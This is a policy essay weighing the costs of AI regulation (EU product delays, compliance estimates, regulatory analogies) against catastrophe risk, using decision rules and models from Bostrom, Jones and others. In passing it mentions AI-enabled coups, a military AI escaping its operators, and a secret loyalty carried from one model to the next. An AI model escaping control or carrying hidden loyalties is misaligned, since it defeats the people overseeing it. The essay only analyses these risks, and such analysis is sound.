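Companies have withheld or delayed several AI products in the European Union, and critics of the AI Act often cite these cases. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) gives the example of Meta, which declined to release an advanced model there and blamed uncertain regulation. The other well-known cases mostly involved privacy or competition law.

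| Product | What happened | Main legal issue |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | Offline for about four weeks in spring 2023 | Privacy |
| Google's Bard chatbot | Arrived about two months after its wider release in May 2023 | Privacy |
| Meta's AI assistant | Paused in June 2024, launched in March 2025 | Privacy |
| Meta's models that handle images as well as text | Withheld from 2024 | Uncertain regulation, especially of training data |
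| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Arrived about five months after its American launch in October 2024 | Competition |

These were losses for European users, though most lasted weeks or months and some led to new protections. Before ChatGPT returned to Italy, OpenAI gave Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data in training and added an age check. Apple's delay was its own decision, not an official order. It said the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest technology firms to open their products to rivals, could force it to weaken security. Apple was also fighting that law, so it had a reason to make the law look harmful.

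None of the delays in the table shows what benefits were lost because of frontier safety rules. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025, after all the delays had begun. Uncertainty about the coming law may have influenced Meta, but its complaints at the time were mostly about whether it could train models on Europeans' public posts, an issue that frontier safety law barely addresses.

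### What compliance costs

Nearly all estimates of the AI Act's costs are forecasts. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that complying could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17 percent to their development costs.

Both figures are upper limits, and the actual cost depends on the company. The 17 percent comes from a 2021 study for the European Commission, led by the Brussels think tank CEPS. Its researchers later stressed that it applied to a firm with none of the required processes in place. A company that already tests its software and keeps good records would pay less. The €400,000 comes from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposes heavy regulation of technology, and is for a small firm with one high-risk system. Most of it would go toward setting up a quality-management system, which the firm would not have to buy again for its next product.

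The forecasts also cover only high-risk systems and predate the Act's final text. The duties on those systems have not started, so nobody can compare the estimates with what companies actually pay. *Red Teaming AI Policy* argues that high costs encourage firms to look for ways around the law, while fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of global revenue encourage them to stay technically compliant. A firm might redesign a product just enough to fall outside the high-risk category, in which case the law would cost money without making anyone safer.

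Measurements for frontier safety law are even harder to find. Only California's law is in force, and it is less than a year old. It does not make companies report what they spend on compliance, and they were already doing much of the work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all published safety frameworks before the law required one.

For a rough sense of scale, suppose a developer employed 40 people full-time to maintain its framework, write reports on new models and handle incidents, at $500,000 each per year. The total would be $20 million a year, which is 4 percent of revenue for a company just above California's $500 million threshold and 0.1 percent for one with $20 billion in revenue. Forty people is probably far more than the paperwork alone requires. The total would be much larger if it included the safety tests themselves, but under California's law the company decides how much testing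 to promise in its framework.

Outside audits will add to this cost in Illinois from 2028. The nearest precedent may be the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which makes large listed companies pay an auditor to check their internal financial controls. In 2009, the Securities and Exchange Commission estimated that complying with this requirement cost companies an average of a little over $2 million a year. AI auditors may charge more because they will need rarer skills and have no settled standards to follow, but the cost would have to be many times higher to matter to a company with billions in revenue.

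### Which rules resemble frontier safety law

| Kind of rule | Best-studied case | What the evidence suggests | Closest AI rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale | American drug law of 1962 | Many fewer new drugs, partly because of the law | A licence to release a model |
| Broad duties on many firms | GDPR | Fewer new apps, though the size of the effect is disputed | The AI Act's high-risk duties |
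| Detailed standards that keep changing | American nuclear plants | Safety rules explain an unknown part of higher costs | Official tests that a model must pass |
| Ban | German nuclear phase-out | €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths | A moratorium on data centres or large models |
| Disclosure and incident reports | Federal crash reports for driverless cars | No sign that it stopped the leading company from growing | The American frontier laws |

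The federal crash-reporting order is the closest match to current American frontier AI law. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. Like California's incident rule, the order does not require companies to get permission to operate. Waymo went from 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024, so the order did not prevent rapid growth, though these figures cannot show whether Waymo would have grown slightly faster without it.

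The order created some needless work. Teoh and colleagues judged that 78 percent of the crashes in their final sample were too minor for a reasonable person to report. Companies also filed so many duplicates and updates that 1,692 records described only 977 incidents. In June 2025 the agency raised the threshold for reporting minor damage. But independent researchers also used the reports to show that Waymo's cars were safer than human drivers, and such evidence can help a company persuade a doubtful city to let it in. A frontier developer might benefit in the same way if its incident reports showed few problems, although California's public summaries may be too general for outsiders to check.

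The largest measured losses therefore come from kinds of rules that the American frontier laws do not contain. Peltzman's work is a serious argument against a licensing agency for AI, and the German study is a serious argument against banning something that has no safe substitute. Neither is much evidence about a duty to publish a safety framework. The AI Act's high-risk duties are closer to the GDPR, so among existing AI rules, they are the ones for which a substantial loss is most plausible. The Act's rules on frontier models fall between disclosure and approval because they require tests but no official consent.

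A disclosure law can also develop into a requirement for prior approval. Under the 1938 drug law, a company could normally start selling a new medicine if the FDA raised no objection within 60 days. The 1962 law required the company to wait for the agency's approval, however long that took. Congress made the change after the thalidomide disaster, which the older rule had largely kept out of the United States. A serious AI accident anywhere in the world could lead to similar demands that New York's new AI office approve models before release.

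## How to weigh a rare catastrophe against widespread lost benefits

Even a perfect estimate of what a safety rule costs in lost benefits would not show whether the rule is worth having. That also depends on how much the rule changes the chance of a catastrophe, and on how bad the catastrophe would be. A simple decision rule combines these quantities. Regulation is worth having if:

**(reduction in private risk − increase in state risk) × loss from a catastrophe > years of delay × yearly benefit of AI**

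- **Reduction in private risk** is the fall, in percentage points, in the chance that private AI causes an existential catastrophe. It needs a fixed period, such as the next 50 years, and state risk needs the same one.
- **Increase in state risk** covers every way the law might make a catastrophe from state-controlled AI more likely, such as giving officials a licence to withhold or pushing research into military laboratories. It is negative if the law also restrains the state.
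- **Loss from a catastrophe** is the value of everything people would lose.
- **Years of delay** is an average. A law that held back half of AI's benefits for four years would count as two years.
- **Yearly benefit of AI** is what AI adds to people's lives in a year, minus the ordinary accidents and crimes it causes.

Stating the loss in years of AI's benefits helps because both sides of the rule are then in years. Suppose a catastrophe would eliminate 1,000 years of benefits, and a law would delay the benefits by two years.

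| Invented figures | Law that gives officials little power | Law that gives officials more power |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in private risk | 0.5 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
| Rise in state risk | 0.2 percentage points | 0.4 percentage points |
| Net fall in risk | 0.3 percentage points | 0.1 percentage points |
| Value of that fall | 3 years | 1 year |
| Cost of delay | 2 years | 2 years |
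| Worth having? | Yes | No |

Both laws make companies equally safe and cause the same delay, so the result depends entirely on state risk. The break-even point is a rise of 0.3 percentage points in that risk. If the law also bound the government and lowered state risk by 0.1 points, it would be worth 6 years, three times the loss from the delay.

The example treats all existential catastrophes as equally bad, which many people would dispute. Under a permanent tyranny people would still be alive, and some of their lives might be worth living. If a tyranny meant losing 500 years of benefits instead of 1,000, and all the added state risk were a risk of tyranny, the law in the right-hand column would be worth 3 years and would pass. Someone who thought a tyranny worse than extinction would more readily reject either law. If a tyranny meant losing 1,500 years of benefits, even the law in the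 left-hand column would only break even.

### Counting future people

The invented figure of 1,000 years could come from counting only people now alive. Suppose they have 40 years left on average and AI makes each year 4 percent better. Losing those 40 years is then as bad as losing AI's benefits for 1,000 years. If AI made each year 20 percent better, it would be as bad as losing the benefits for only 200 years. People who expect more from AI therefore have a reason to accept less delay, even if they agree with others about the risk.

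Future generations change the calculation far more. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) imagines a civilisation that has settled the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies with roughly 10 trillion stars. If each star supported 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling it would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives. Bostrom argues that someone who wants as many good lives as possible should still put reducing existential risk ahead of developing technology faster, because galaxies last for billions of years and any delay people could realistically cause would last only years or decades. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

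The table applies the decision rule to a law that lowers private risk by 0.5 points and delays AI by two years.

| Loss from a catastrophe | Value of a net fall of 0.3 points | Largest rise in state risk at which the law breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 200 years (existing people, large benefits from AI) | 0.6 years | None; state risk would have to fall by 0.5 points |
| 1,000 years (existing people, smaller benefits) | 3 years | 0.3 points |
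| 1 billion years (future people too) | 3 million years | Just under 0.5 points |

By Bostrom's argument, a two-year delay hardly matters when a billion years are at stake, so someone who accepts it can dismiss most complaints about slower products. But a lasting tyranny is also an existential catastrophe, so they still have to oppose a law that increases the risk from state-controlled AI more than it reduces the risk from private AI.

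### Bostrom's case for a short wait

Bostrom's later paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), counts only people who already exist. He compares developing superintelligence to having dangerous surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence might cure the diseases of ageing. If everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, the average person could expect to live about another 1,400 years, compared with 40 now.

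In the simplest version, people either launch superintelligence immediately or never do. If the chance that it kills everyone is *x*, launching gives an expected (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years of life. This exceeds the 40 years expected without it whenever *x* is below about 97 percent. The threshold depends heavily on how much superintelligence would extend life. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would fall to 33 percent.

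Waiting becomes an option in the next version. Each year of safety research lowers the risk of the launch by a fixed proportion, but people keep dying in the meantime. The best wait, in years, is

(1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p* is the starting risk, *r* is the continuous rate at which research reduces it, *m*₀ is the present yearly death rate (1/40) and *m*₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). If the logarithm is zero or negative, waiting does not pay. The formula gives these results:

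| Starting risk | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

A long delay is worthwhile only when the initial risk is high and safety research advances at a moderate pace. If the research is very slow, waiting is pointless, and if it is very fast, a short delay is enough to remove most of the risk.

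Another version assumes that researchers learn fastest when they can study the finished system. The best course is then often to develop the technology quickly and pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This would favour a rule that applied just before release over one that slowed early research.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. Someone who is 85 or seriously ill may not survive a ten-year wait, while a healthy 20-year-old probably would and could benefit from a safer launch. In Bostrom's analysis, giving extra weight to the worst-off usually shortens the wait, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose.

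In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. But Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support any policy, and the paper's forum version advises readers not to dwell on the specific numbers. He had planned a second analysis that counted future people but set it aside. Judging by his 2003 argument, it would probably favour much longer waits.

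### Jones's models of growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones reaches more cautious answers in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), even with generous assumptions about AI. He supposes that AI makes people's consumption grow by 10 percent a year, but that each year of using it carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year, so the 1 percent risk is as bad for them as losing 6 percent of their consumption. The growth is worth 10 percent, so they should go ahead. If the yearly risk were 2 percent, the equivalent loss would be 12 percent, and they should never start.

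As people grow richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying, so at some point they should stop using the AI. When they should stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. In economists' standard logarithmic model, where every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, people should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If well-being instead levels off towards a ceiling at a typical rate, they should stop after four and a half years, when the total risk has reached 4 percent.

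In Jones's second model, people face a risk of extinction only once, at the start, and AI can improve medicine. The table gives the largest risk worth taking.

| How extra consumption affects well-being | AI brings 10% growth only | AI also doubles life expectancy |
|---|---|---|
| Almost logarithmic | 35% | 57% |
| Levels off | 4.9% | 29% |
| Levels off faster | 1.9% | 26.5% |

In the two lower rows, wealth alone justifies little risk. Even infinite consumption would raise the limits only to about 7 percent and 2.6 percent, because well-being has a ceiling. Longer lives justify much more risk because they directly offset the danger of early death. Medicine is therefore the most important benefit in both Bostrom's and Jones's work, and a law that delayed only chatbots or advertising software would do far less harm than their figures suggest.

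Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk in Jones's model. If AI brings infinite consumption but does not lengthen lives, the acceptable risk in the middle row falls from about 7 percent to 3 percent, because more is at stake. If AI also doubles life expectancy, the acceptable risk rises from about 30 percent to 91 percent, because every future generation would live longer too. Jones compares using AI now with never using it, which explains the apparent conflict with *Astronomical Waste*. A two-year delay would still let nearly all those generations have the medicine. Jones accepts that waiting may be best while safety work can still lower the risk.

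*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) assumes that AI will arrive anyway and estimates how much it is worth spending to make it safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's yearly output per person. Jones allows for the possibility that much of the spending would fail. In most of his scenarios, it is still worth spending at least 1 percent of national output a year, even if future generations are given no weight. In most of the exceptions, the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

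For the United States, 1 percent of GDP would be close to $300 billion a year, far more than the cost of complying with the frontier laws. That is a good argument for funding safety research but a weaker one for any particular law, because requiring companies to publish a framework might cost very little and also prevent very little.

These models help to estimate the losses from a catastrophe and from delay, but none of their decision rules accounts for the risk that a government might misuse AI. Extinction is the only catastrophe they include, and their results don't depend on who controls the AI.

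### What the published probabilities measure

The best-known figure for state risk is Caplan's estimate of the chance of a lasting totalitarian world government. The Econlib post that quotes the estimate includes his admission that it involves guesswork. Caplan adds that anyone who fears for the future because of his chapter is taking him too seriously.

The best-known estimate of the risk from misalignment comes from the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, which put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at about one in ten over the next century. Ord started from the view, common among experts, that AI had roughly an even chance of outperforming people at almost every task within that time. Katja Grace and colleagues later surveyed more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate was 5 or 10 percent depending on the wording of the question. Tom Davidson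 gave a newer but even rougher figure for AI-enabled coups in his interview with AXRP.

| Source | Outcome | Period | Estimate | How they reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan, 2008 | Totalitarian world government lasting at least 1,000 years | Begins within 1,000 years | 5% | Personal judgment from the history of totalitarian states |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 100 years | About 10% | Personal judgment, starting from expert forecasts |
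| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | 100 years in one version of the question, no limit in others | Median of 5% or 10% | Researchers' individual judgments |
| Davidson, 2025 | AI-enabled coup in the United States | Depends on when sufficiently capable AI arrives | About 10% | Two uncertain steps, each with a guessed probability |

Spread evenly over ten centuries, Caplan's figure is about 0.5 percent per century, a twentieth of Ord's. That ratio is not a reliable comparison of the danger from governments and companies. Caplan wrote long before today's AI, and if AI makes lasting tyranny easier, much of the risk could fall in this century. Ord's figure covers unaligned AI whoever builds it, including a military system that escapes its operators. Davidson's figure concerns one country, where a regime installed by a coup might last only a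 few years.

The estimates also overlap. A dictator might seize power with AI that later turned out to be misaligned, and that disaster could count towards both Ord's figure and Davidson's. Ord accounted for how he expected people to respond to the danger, so his figure may already include some effect of future regulation.

The decision rule depends on what a law would change, so a legislator who knew only the exact size of the two dangers would not know how to vote. Suppose the risk from governments were 10 percent and the risk from companies 2 percent. A law that cut the companies' risk to 1 percent and left governments alone would still be worth 10 years of benefits in the earlier example. To defeat it, opponents would have to show that it increased the risk from governments or caused too much delay.

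### Are the numbers too uncertain to use?

One could reasonably object that nobody knows any of these probabilities well enough to base a law on them. The conclusion in the invented example changes when the rise in state risk goes from 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, and no existing method could detect so small a difference. Jones's result changes from 40 years of using AI to none when the yearly risk goes from 1 to 2 percent, and he calls both figures "completely made up". He also told Gilson (2026) that he could not give an exact figure for safety spending.

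The models can also contain errors. In *‘The AI Dilemma’*, Houlden (2024) extended Jones's work to cover AI pauses, then reported in August 2025 that a coding mistake had affected the results. In the corrected results, some pauses were worthwhile after all. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, calls any estimate of how much risk to accept very speculative, though he was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few percent.

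Refusing to use numbers does not remove the judgment, however. A legislator who rejects a law as too costly has assumed that it would prevent very little, with or without a figure. A more practical approach is to start with the delay and ask how much good the law would have to do. If a catastrophe would cost 1,000 years of benefits, the net fall in risk would have to exceed:

- 1 in 12,000 for a disclosure law that delayed AI by a month
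- 1 in 500 for a licensing law that delayed it by two years
- 1 in 100 for a ten-year moratorium

People whose estimates of the total risk differ by a factor of ten might still agree that the disclosure law is justified. Justifying the moratorium requires much better evidence that it would work and that enforcing it would not strengthen the state too much.

This approach works less well when the stakes are astronomical. With a billion years at risk, a one-in-a-million change in the chance of catastrophe is worth a thousand years of delay. Supporters of almost any law could claim that it has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction, and opponents could claim that it has the same chance of causing permanent tyranny. Neither claim should count for much without evidence or a plausible account of how it would happen. Forethought's description of a secret loyalty passing from one model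 to the next at least gives engineers an account they can examine.

### Which mistakes can people undo?

Uncertainty is also a reason to prefer mistakes that people can correct. Jones cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that it can be best to delay a transformative technology if its harms are hard to reverse, because waiting lets people learn more before they commit.

A bad rule is usually easier to undo than a bad concentration of power. The European Union postponed its high-risk duties before they took effect, and Colorado replaced its AI Act with a milder law. A ruler who controlled an automated army could stop the voters, judges and rivals who might otherwise remove him, and extinction would leave nobody to correct the mistake. It would therefore be better to err by passing a law that caused some delay than by allowing either outcome, provided the law did not itself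 create the concentration of power.

Bad rules can last a long time, and some of their harm can't be undone. America's 1962 drug law is still in force, and repealing it would not bring back patients who died waiting for a treatment. Bostrom warns that a short pause in AI could become a permanent ban without anyone intending it. He compares this to a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. Each time the launch date came, the people in charge might prefer to wait a little longer. Competition would probably prevent this, but a single dominant government or an international body could keep delaying.

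This possibility can change the result of the decision rule. Suppose a moratorium has a 90 percent chance of ending after 2 years and a 10 percent chance of lasting 50. The average delay is 6.8 years, so a net fall in risk of 0.3 points, enough to justify a 3-year delay, would no longer justify the moratorium. If an expiry date reduced the chance of a 50-year ban to 1 percent, the average delay would fall to about 2.5 years and the moratorium would be justified.

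Bostrom thinks the safest kind of pause is one in which the leading company uses up its own head start. Such a pause needs no new enforcement agency and ends when a rival catches up, but the leader may have only a few months to spare. A government moratorium could last longer, but if it exempted national security, it could push AI work into the military and make a coup more likely. An international ban that covered governments too might avoid that problem, but it would be the hardest to end, and its enforcement system could itself become oppressive. Caplan similarly warns that exaggerated fears of doom could be used to justify a world government.

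Opponents of regulation can also argue from reversibility. If legislators leave companies alone now, they can still pass a law later, once they know more. But waiting works only if people survive the first serious failure and no company becomes too powerful to regulate in the meantime.

Rules that respond to evidence can limit both mistakes. In another of Bostrom's models, researchers repeatedly test a finished system without knowing how dangerous it is. The best policy is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, which does better than any date fixed in advance. The model's tests are crude and usually can't distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one, but they can reveal a very dangerous system. The policy works only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

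A law could follow the same principle by stating what evidence would end a restriction, letting courts enforce that condition, and making the restriction expire unless legislators renewed it. These protections would work best against inertia, and much less well against a government that had already used the restriction to take control of the leading AI companies, since it might be able to force a renewal or ignore the courts.
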